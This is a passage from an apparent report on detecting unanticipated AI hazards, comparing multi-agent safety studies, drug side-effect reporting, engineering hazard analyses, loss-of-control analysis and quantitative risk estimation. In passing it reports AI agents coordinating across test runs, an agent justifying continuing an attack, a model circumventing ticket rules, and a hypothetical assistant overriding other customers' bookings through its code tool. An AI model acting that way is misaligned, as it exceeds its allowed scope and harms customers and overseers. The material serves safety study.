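The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only five for the older Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. Better models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second job, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly false, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't infer a team's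 behaviour from the single agent's, or from the same team's behaviour on another job.

To find the cause, the researchers had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that patients would come to harm, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Each programmer kept to its own part, as instructed, and no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis job shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation fits the news job less well, since it held consistently there only for Opus 4.7.

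The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for safety, with the authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The study ran each set-up about 30 times and used only Claude models, so other models may need a different remedy.

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal, unlike nine copies in one team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare one agent serving everybody with a group in which each person had a separate agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the separate agents could send each other messages.

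| Setting and measure | One agent for everybody | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic, with facts arriving in pieces: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

With the computing budget, many agents in large groups did nothing. As groups grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

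The fourth setting, group orders and bookings, is closest to the travel firm's business. In each scenario, one person made a special request, such as paying more than an even share of the lodging so that friends could pay less. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet received it at checkout. The travel firm would not find this failure by testing with one customer at a time.

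The researchers then tried a simple remedy, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran the failed cases with Opus 5, 73% succeeded with this change and 46% without it. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success rate above the single agent's, so using several agents isn't always worse. But each setting needed its own remedy, and someone had to find the problem first.

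Copies of one model can also cause problems by all doing the same thing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared the same information. One model, Haiku, chose the same option every time. With two other models, groups completed more when each agent's prompt contained a different number. For an airline, thousands of booking assistants might all try to book the same replacement flight.

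Agents have also influenced each other in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that, in the AI Security Institute's case, copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories. It also describes a case from OpenAI material in which an agent justified continuing a real attack by pointing to what other agents were doing. An investigator who reads one agent's record at a time could easily miss such links.

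### How medicine does it

Medicine has much more experience of finding harm after release. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, left the market in 1961, governments set up schemes for doctors to report suspected side effects. Reports from doctors can work well even when they cover few cases. The doctors who raised the alarm about fenfluramine, the appetite suppressant mentioned earlier, described only 24 patients in 1997.

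So few cases were enough because the doctors knew what a healthy heart valve looks like, rarely saw such damage in patients of that age, and could see from the records which drugs each patient had taken. Other doctors could then examine their own patients. Manufacturers also have to report side effects they hear about, and in the US they have 15 days to do so if the side effect is both serious and missing from the drug's label. Regulators combine the reports and check whether a complaint is reported more often with one drug than with others. They also use prescription records to estimate roughly how many people took the drug.

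In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of drug side effects went unreported. Reporting still works because a drug stays the same for years and thousands of trained people are looking for the same kinds of harm, so even a small fraction of the cases can reveal a pattern.

AI has few of these advantages. A general-purpose model has no such label, and deployers keep changing their systems, so two reports on "the booking assistant" may be about different versions. No profession examines people who have used a chatbot. Above all, nobody outside the companies knows how many people used a given model for a given purpose.

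AI developers can search records of what their systems did, whereas drug regulators have no comparable record of what happened to patients. In August, Anthropic went back to a test from January and found an intrusion that everyone had missed. But usually only the developer and the deployer hold these records, so outsiders depend on their willingness to search them. When people run an openly available model on their own computers, the developer has no record.

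## How do engineering methods of hazard analysis cope with an open-ended system?

Engineers who design aircraft, chemical plants and cars try to find hazards before accidents happen. They use structured methods to work through a design step by step, and the travel firm could apply these methods to its booking assistant. But every method starts from something the analyst already knows, such as a list of functions or a named accident. If nothing in that starting material leads to an unanticipated capability, the analyst will probably miss it.

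### Where each method starts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, starts from a list of a system's parts or functions. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. For each function, the analyst lists the ways it could fail, and the effects, possible causes and means of detecting each failure. She scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores, and addresses the failures with the highest results first.

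A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the design intent, a statement of what each part of a process should do. A team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to this statement to identify possible deviations. If a pump should deliver 100 litres a minute, the team considers what could make it deliver nothing, or 200 litres, and what would happen next. Without a stated intent, the team has nothing to apply the guidewords to.

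To draw a fault tree, an analyst names one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes with AND if the outcome needs all of them, and with OR if any one is enough. For example, a false refund might need a false claim AND a failed check, and the false claim might come from a customer OR from instructions hidden in an email. An event tree works forwards from one initiating event, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to the possible outcomes.

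A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree around a critical event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards on the paths between them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for people losing control of a powerful AI agent, and lists as one cause that the AI "develops emergent capabilities". An analyst can therefore include unanticipated capabilities as a general cause and add general safeguards such as red teaming, but she can't add a specific safeguard until she knows what the capability is.

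Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from losses, which are outcomes the people involved want to avoid. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, what actions each controller can take, and what feedback it receives. For every action, she considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller takes it in the wrong situation, fails to take it when needed, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. Finally, she works out what could lead to each unsafe action. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed the method for complex systems in which an accident can happen even though every part works as designed.

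### Two analyses of the booking assistant

Three rows of a failure mode table for the assistant might look like this, with scores that are only illustrative.

| Function | Failure | Effect | Cause | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | Books the wrong date | Customer misses the trip or pays again | Model misreads "next Friday" | 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 |
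| Pay a refund | Pays the same refund twice | Firm loses the fare | Assistant repeats the payment after a slow reply | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |
| Convert a price with the code tool | Uses an old exchange rate | Customer sees the wrong price | Program keeps yesterday's rate | 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 |

The firm would deal with wrong dates first, perhaps by having the assistant repeat the full date and wait for the customer's approval before it books.

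For STPA, suppose the firm lists three losses: a customer loses money or a trip, the firm loses money, and private data reach a stranger. The assistant controls the booking and payment systems, and clerks supervise the assistant. Three unsafe actions might be:

| Action | When it is unsafe | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant changes a booking | The booking's owner has not agreed | The owner loses a trip |
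| Assistant confirms a new flight time | It changes the booking but sends no confirmation | The customer misses the flight |
| Clerk suspends the assistant | The clerk acts only after many false refunds | The firm loses money |

The analyst turns each row into a requirement. From the first row, she would require that nobody's booking changes without the owner's consent.

Suppose the assistant turns out to be able to write and run code that changes other customers' bookings, because its code tool is connected to the booking database. A customer asks for a seat on a full flight, and the assistant moves another passenger to a later one. This is plausible, because Claude Opus 4.5 found ways around a simulated airline's ticket rules without being told to look for them.

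The failure mode table would probably miss this. It lists the code tool only as a currency converter, and the converter works perfectly. The booking function hasn't failed either, since the customer gets the seat she wanted. A careful analyst could add "does something unintended" as a possible failure of every function, but she would then have to ask what else the code tool can do, and the firm couldn't answer that question.

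A HAZOP team might do better by luck. If the design intent is to change one booking, the guideword "more" would lead the team to consider that the assistant could change several. The team might then trace this to the code tool, or might attribute it to a mistyped booking reference and stop there. A fault tree would help only if somebody had already chosen an unauthorised change as the top event.

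The first STPA row covers the stranger's lost trip even though the analyst knew nothing about the code. Whether it protects the stranger depends on where the firm enforces the requirement. The program can bypass a line in the assistant's instructions or a check on the form the assistant normally uses to submit changes, but it fails if the booking system requires the owner's consent for every change, whichever tool sends it. An analyst who thinks of the code tool as a calculator may leave its connection to the database off her diagram and put the check in the wrong place.

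STPA also depends on a list, the list of losses. The travel firm's three losses all affect the firm or its customers, so no row would cover a program that attacks another company's servers. Still, a list of losses is much shorter than a list of capabilities, and a hotel manager or a customer can point out a missing loss without knowing anything about language models.

### Trials on machine-learning systems

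Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tested both methods on models that generate images from written descriptions. They gathered information in workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models. One researcher then led an FMEA and an STPA of each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and use by an artist. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

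For the training data, the researchers found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe actions with STPA. For the model and its filters, they found 14 failure modes and 16 unsafe actions. In both analyses of the training data, they noticed a hazard they had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists would then find the product less useful. With STPA, they also found failures between teams, such as filtering requirements that reach the product team too late.

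This is good evidence that analysts can find plausible hazards without knowing how a model works inside. It doesn't show how many hazards they missed, because nobody has a complete list to compare with theirs. The same people ran both methods, so ideas from one analysis could have carried over to the other. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

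These analyses took little enough time to be encouraging for a small company. Reviewing the travel firm's 3,000 combinations of capability, setting and user would take 500 hours, more than 40 times as long as one of them. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the engineering methods, because the researchers did not attempt complete analyses.

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Many liked the structure that FMEA and STPA would bring to their work, but they worried about systems with no defined application, or with many, such as image generators and large language models. One researcher said that it was hard even to list a large model's functions, because there are no longer boundaries between them.

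A later study suggests that STPA does not fully escape this problem. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. For the image generators, they found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, because they couldn't tell whether anyone could control a given hazard within that boundary. They could leave the model's capabilities open, but they had to narrow the analysis to making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard.

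They also extended STPA's last step, in which the analyst works out what could lead to each unsafe action, to cover capabilities that change over time. Analysts normally apply STPA to systems with fixed capabilities, so they don't typically consider what happens when retraining, an update or wider use makes the safeguards inadequate. For the travel firm, the extended step would prompt the analyst to look for safeguards that work only because the assistant is not yet good enough to defeat them, such as a password that a more capable assistant could find by reading the firm's old emails. The analyst can identify these safeguards without predicting when the assistant will be able to defeat them.

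### Methods for loss of control

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for methods suited to an even more open-ended case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They pieced together a description of a typical company from public documents.

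They set most of the older methods aside before starting:

- Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties trace harm to parts that fail, and need a clear trigger. Control may slip away gradually, with no such event.
- HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent, and is not meant for a system that may work against its controls.
- FMEA covers the failures of individual parts better than the ways in which working parts interact.

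They also decided against estimating probabilities, partly because a catastrophic loss of control has never happened.

One of the three methods kept was a relative of STPA for early designs. Using it to read companies' published safety documents as if they were the plans for a machine revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody who could cut it back. Companies may well have such a person and not say so in public.

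The analysis using STPA itself identified eight hazards. One is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities, which describes in general terms what goes wrong when a capability surprises its developer. The corresponding requirement is that the company must detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This puts the problem on the list before anyone knows which capability will cause it, but the company still depends on testing and monitoring to detect the mismatch. One of the unsafe actions identified in the analysis is that the safety team shuts an agent down too late, either because the warning is slow to arrive or because the team needs approval first.

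The remaining method, functional resonance analysis, is used to find problems that arise from ordinary variation when nothing has failed. The researchers describe four such patterns. In one, a company replaces its model overnight while its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one. In another, a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and ends up checking that the two agree instead of judging the code independently.

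These findings are useful, but they don't prove that the rejected methods would have missed the same hazards, because the researchers rejected them on theoretical grounds without trying them on the same case. A fault tree with "the safety team acts too late" as its top event could easily include a slow warning. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and that other analysts would have drawn up different lists. They did not rank the hazards because this would require records that only developers have.

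Mylius (2025) reached a similar view of STPA in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He applied the method to a published safety argument for controlling an AI system and found that it could reveal causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests, to check what they cover.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that frontier AI strains the older methods because engineers developed them for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and parts that interact in complicated ways. They describe one adaptation in which analysts start from a general classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances. Such classifications can reduce blind spots, but they take a long time to develop and may look more complete than they are.

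Their paper lists two problems directly relevant to unanticipated capabilities. Nobody has a settled way to include unknown risks when identifying what could cause harm, or to identify events that have no precedent. The researchers classify both as challenges to established risk management, rather than as failures by companies to apply what experts already agree on. If they are right, a developer could follow the existing standards diligently and still have both problems. Many safeguards for AI are also too new for anyone to know how well they work, so even a hazard table entry that correctly identifies a hazard may list a control that fails.

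### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), that deals explicitly with unknown hazards. It covers driver assistance and self-driving systems that can cause accidents even when nothing is broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake hard on a motorway. The camera, computer and brakes all work, but the system isn't good enough at recognising objects.

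Engineers who follow the standard divide driving scenarios into four areas: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe. The scenario with the confusing road sign is unknown and unsafe until someone comes across it. When a test drive reveals it, it becomes known and unsafe. It becomes known and safe once the engineers have improved the system and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. They aim to leave as little as possible in the unsafe areas, especially the unknown one.

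Part of this search can be automated. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that generates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages and runs an autonomous navigation system through them in simulation. When the navigation system crosses a safety boundary, the program flags the layout as a newly discovered unsafe scenario for engineers to work on.

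Engineers also need to decide how much unknown risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example for emergency braking, in which the system should not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and cause 300,000 such collisions, the limit is one unnecessary braking event per 2 million kilometres. The manufacturer then has to test the system over enough distance to show that it stays below the limit. Betschinske and colleagues found that such testing often requires an impractical amount of driving, and that no alternative can fully replace that driving. The standard therefore also requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the system after release.

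Even with this difficulty, the approach suits driving much better than it suits a general-purpose model. The process begins with a specification, and the standard defines "intended functionality" as specified functionality. The manufacturer also states the conditions in which the system should work, such as motorways in dry weather. In any scenario, the car can only steer, accelerate, brake and take a few other actions, and a tester can recognise a collision. Traffic statistics provide a benchmark. A developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable specification or benchmark, and each new tool adds unknown scenarios while testers are still working through the old ones.

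ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, though it does cover a driver who falls asleep while the car steers itself. An equivalent standard for booking assistants would exclude refund fraud and instructions hidden in emails.

Engineers have trouble analysing the hazards of even a simple product without knowing how it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of an electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, put one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all these arrangements is harder than analysing one actual car. The developer of an AI model faces far more variety, because thousands of products are built on the same model.

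### Restrict the system or start from the losses?

One response is to restrict the system until somebody can list its functions. The travel firm could replace the code tool with a fixed currency converter and let the assistant use only a few approved operations for bookings and payments. The firm could then do a nearly complete FMEA of those operations, and the assistant could no longer run a program that moves strangers to later flights.

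Without the code tool, the firm would lose some of what it paid for, such as the assistant's ability to sort fares in an unusual way or work out which customers a cancelled flight affects. Restrictions can also be tighter than safety requires. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of a driving model exposed to sensor noise, found that a single noise limit was too strict for four of the six driving scenarios tested. A manufacturer that applied that limit everywhere would switch the system off in conditions the system could handle.

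Restricting tools doesn't restrict what the assistant writes to customers, either. Chipotle's chatbot wrote Python code using only its chat window, and Air Canada's caused harm by giving a wrong answer about fares. The travel firm could rule out such surprises only by limiting the assistant to prepared answers. It would then hardly need a general-purpose model, and a developer that restricted its model this far would have little to sell.

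The other approach is to start from the losses and leave the list of capabilities open, as in STPA. This preserves more of the model's usefulness but takes skilled work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that STPA's use is limited by its cost rather than its value. Language models can make the analysis cheaper, but a tool built on them introduces new hazards. For example, someone could tamper with the system description so that the tool misses a danger.

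STPA can show a manager that the assistant must not change a booking without consent, but not how often it would try to, so she can't tell from the analysis how much a safeguard is worth. A requirement protects people only if the firm can enforce it. The firm can put a consent check in its own booking system, but it has no comparable control over a stranger who believes a false email from the assistant.

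The travel firm should use the losses to decide which restrictions are worthwhile. It could require the owner's consent for every booking change, keep the limit on refunds, and cut the code tool off from the booking database and the internet. The assistant could still use the tool to sort fares from data the firm supplies. These restrictions would stop the program that moves strangers to other flights, even if nobody had foreseen it.

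A model developer can't do the same for every product built on its model, because it controls neither the travel firm's booking system nor the connections of its code tool. But it can tell the firm about capabilities it discovers after release. The firm then has to check whether its safeguards still work, and should check again whenever it switches to a new version of the model, even if the developer has reported nothing new.

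## Can risk be put in numbers when some hazards are unknown?

The travel firm can require consent for every booking change without knowing how often its assistant would otherwise make changes without it. But safeguards cost money, and to choose between them the firm needs some idea of how often problems occur and how much those problems cost. It can calculate part of this from its tests and its record of past problems. It has to judge the rest, and researchers have proposed several ways to make that judgement more systematic.

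### What a clean test record allows

Suppose the firm runs its assistant through 10,000 test conversations and finds no false refund. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the test could easily have missed a rare failure. If each conversation independently fails with probability *p*, the probability that *n* conversations all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is very close to *p* = 3/*n*. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound.

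| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it permits at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The right-hand column shows upper limits rather than forecasts, since the assistant may never fail. But a manager who hears "10,000 tests without a failure" probably won't realize that the assistant could still fail as many as 300 times a day.

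The calculation assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same source as real use. Testers rarely achieve this. If they write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 10,000 results from only 100 situations, so for failures that depend on the situation, the bound is nearer to 3/100, or 3%. Real users also differ from testers. A thief searches for a conversation that works and then repeats it, rather than choosing conversations at random.

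The source also has to stay the same. When the developer updates the model, the firm has 10,000 clean tests of an assistant it no longer uses. It may have good reason to think that the new version behaves like the old one, but that judgement doesn't come from the formula. A new tool or a trick that spreads quickly among users has the same effect as an update.

Even if every assumption holds, the bound covers only the frequency of the kinds of failure that the testers would recognise. It does not measure severity, so three hundred failures could be wrong answers about baggage or emptied bank accounts.

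### The chance that the next problem is new

Once the assistant is in use, the firm can collect reports of problems, sort them into types, and estimate the chance that the next report will be of a type it has never seen. That chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of reports. If the firm has 500 reports and 30 types have occurred only once, the estimate is 30/500, or 6%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate because the mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

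This works because a report removed at random from the 500 can stand in for the next one to arrive. It would look new only if no other report were of the same type, which is true of 30 of the 500.

A firm can use the estimate to decide when to stop searching. If 300 of 500 problems found in open-ended testing were of types seen only once, more testing would probably find many new types. If the estimate were 6%, the firm could expect about six of its next 100 reports to be of types missing from its records.

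Like the 3/*n* bound, this estimate assumes that the reports are independent draws from an unchanging source. Ten customers who copy the same trick from a website produce ten reports but only one independent discovery. An update to the assistant can introduce problems that were impossible when the firm collected its 500 reports. The estimate also depends on how finely the firm sorts its reports. If it splits "wrong date" into outbound and return flights, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise, even though the assistant has not changed.

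The 6% also doesn't measure how many types are missing or how severe a new type will be. It could consist of one fairly common problem that nobody has noticed yet, or of thousands of very rare ones. The first report of a new type might be a spelling mistake or a $500,000 fraud.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the likelihood of reactor accidents before there was a record of them. They use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break an accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiply the estimates. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup pump then fails one time in 100, both will happen about once in 100,000 years, which is longer than any reactor has run.

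Probabilistic risk assessment works well when engineers know a system's parts and how often each one fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is harder to apply to a modern AI model. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The model may also fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

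Their version of the method has three parts. The assessor begins with a classification of the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, like the one in the previous section, and samples hazards from each branch.

She then models risk pathways, the chains of cause and effect that lead from an aspect of the system to harm in society. She can trace them forwards or backwards. For the travel firm, one pathway might start with the ability to write programs, continue through instructions hidden in a customer's email, and end with a series of false refunds. If she works backwards from "a stranger loses money", she might find a second pathway that doesn't involve the code tool.

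Finally, the assessor places each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity. Each band typically covers a factor of ten, and reference examples help assessors use the scales consistently. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to exact probabilities because new or very rare events have little or no past data to calculate from. The assessor also records her evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

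A risk assessor can use ranges to reflect her uncertainty, but they are wide. Suppose she estimates that refund fraud will happen between once in ten years and once in 100 years, and will lose the firm $100,000 to $1 million each time. The expected loss is then between $1,000 and $100,000 a year. She can use that range to rank refund fraud above a spelling mistake, but not to decide whether the firm should hire another clerk.

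For hazards outside the list, Wisakanto and colleagues use a table that separates what assessors are aware of from what they understand. A sudden jump in a model's abilities is a known unknown, because people expect such jumps but do not know what form they will take. Assessors can prepare for these jumps with scenarios and projections. For risks that nobody is aware of or understands, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend exploring failure modes, adapting the threat models and repeating the assessment. They also advise leaving an ample buffer in the estimate.

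Adding a buffer for unlisted hazards is sensible, but no data can show how large it should be. A firm that doubles its total to allow for them assumes they will cost as much as all the listed hazards combined. That may be far too much for a system limited to a few approved operations, and far too little for an agent with internet access.

### Turning test scores into risk estimates

Many steps in a risk pathway have no measurable failure rate, so assessors ask experts for estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot study on hacking, to learn what a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) indicates about the danger it poses.

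The experts considered a criminal group attacking a large American company and estimated its chance of succeeding at one step, creating working malware. The researchers took the chance without a language model, 25%, from professional forecasters. The experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. For each task, they assumed that it was the hardest one the criminals' model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate alone, five to discuss it in their group and two and a half to revise it.

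The researchers invited 20 people, and seven completed the workshop. Two of the seven had misunderstood the question, which left five. Those five gave the following final estimates for three of the tasks.

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| About 2 hours | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 5.5 hours | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

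On the hardest task, the answers average 58%, but nobody's answer was close to that. The groups disagreed about what the exercises measure. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard exercises would help them greatly. Group B replied that real malware involves many messy, connected problems, while the exercises test one neat problem at a time. More tests of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest more direct measurements, such as comparing how well people carry out a step with and without a model's help.

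Discussion seems to have reduced disagreement within each group but not between the groups. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. If everyone had taken part in a single discussion, the final answers might have been much closer, but not necessarily more accurate.

The same organisation, SaferAI, led a larger study later that year. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In each, the expected yearly damage is

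number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine made two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for one of the attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A single round could require 50 estimates from each expert, along with ranges and reasons.

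The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Errors in quantities also multiply, so if an expert's estimates of the attackers, the attempts and the damage are each three times too high, the estimated total is 27 times too high.

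Some of the answers show how hard the task was. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting figure for attacks without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all.

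Using the models, the researchers estimate that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage for seven of the nine attacks. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and publish them so that others can pinpoint where they disagree. They also say that their method does not cover entirely new threats. If nobody has ever carried out an attack, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any improvement still gives zero.

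### Language models as the experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive. A Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise, typically takes three or four months. Several hundred experts worked over several years on a well-known assessment of five American nuclear plants. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't repeat this kind of work for each release.

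Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate five security experts for the other eight attacks. In the ransomware case, its probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts', but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Its estimates of total risk were also lower, in places by more than a factor of ten. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes checks on such simulated experts, including whether their estimates change in the right direction when the attacker is more capable or the victim better defended, though this check doesn't show whether they have the size of the risk right.

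Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the idea further in *Scalable Delphi*. They first asked panels of language models to predict how AI agents had scored on three hacking benchmarks, where the true scores were known. The two leading models' predictions were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

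Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the malware pilot with a panel using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The two human groups had differed by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by only 5. The model can therefore reproduce one group's estimates, but this doesn't show that the estimates are correct, because nobody can observe the true chance that such a criminal group succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz accept this limit and say that expert panels have it too.

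Their method also makes mistakes easier to trace. In a ransomware question, most of the simulated experts multiplied the usual ransom by 30%, the share of victims who pay, although the question covered only victims who pay. The researchers found this mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. A method that is easy to repeat would be especially useful after a model update, when old statistics lose their value.

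But five experts simulated by the same model are not independent of one another. After the panels exchanged views, answers from different characters played by the same model differed by only 0.5 points per question, while answers from the same character played by different models differed by 4.4 points. A firm that wants a second opinion should therefore use a second model, and preferably consult some people too.

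### Scenarios and underwriters

All of these methods estimate the probability of an event that somebody has already described. "Dark Speculation", by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes making the description of possible events a regular job. Scenario writers would work with underwriters, the people at an insurance company who judge how risky something is and decide on what terms to insure it.

The proposal builds on their division of events into observed, imagined and unimagined. In their model, an event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but never back, so the model assumes that nobody forgets a scenario. Given enough time, every possible event would happen and be observed. The writers are meant to identify these events sooner and with smaller losses. They also counter what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that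 the worst event so far is the worst possible.

For the losses, the paper starts from a standard insurance model. If *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events up to time *t*, and *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on are the losses they cause, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*)

Events occur at random at an average rate λ, and the average loss per event is ξ, so the expected total loss over time *t* is λ × *t* × ξ. If the travel firm suffers a refund fraud once every two years on average and each one costs $20,000, it should expect to lose $10,000 a year, or $50,000 over five years. The full model from Carpenter and colleagues also includes a gradual trend and small fluctuations, but their scenarios concern only the sudden losses. They calculate the total as the sum of losses from observed, imagined and unimagined events, so they can study each group separately.

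Each round of the proposed cycle has these steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes one detailed scenario of a catastrophe. It specifies who acts, what they do, in what order and in what setting.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really happened.
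4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events into one estimate.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate, and starts again with a new scenario.

A good scenario should include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and needs a laboratory to make it. A government that reads the scenario could watch for suspicious purchases by laboratories, even if it did not trust the underwriters' estimate of its probability.

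### A car bomb in Atlanta

American insurers already do something similar. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, they have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter and colleagues quote a scenario that the US Treasury sent to insurers in 2024, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies the coordinates, the amounts of explosive and caesium, the wind speed and direction, and the neighbourhoods contaminated. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and the medical costs of workers in the area.

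An insurer can give a useful answer even though no such attack has happened in Atlanta. It knows which buildings it covers, so it can map the contaminated area and add up the policies inside it. Details such as the wind determine which policies fall inside that area.

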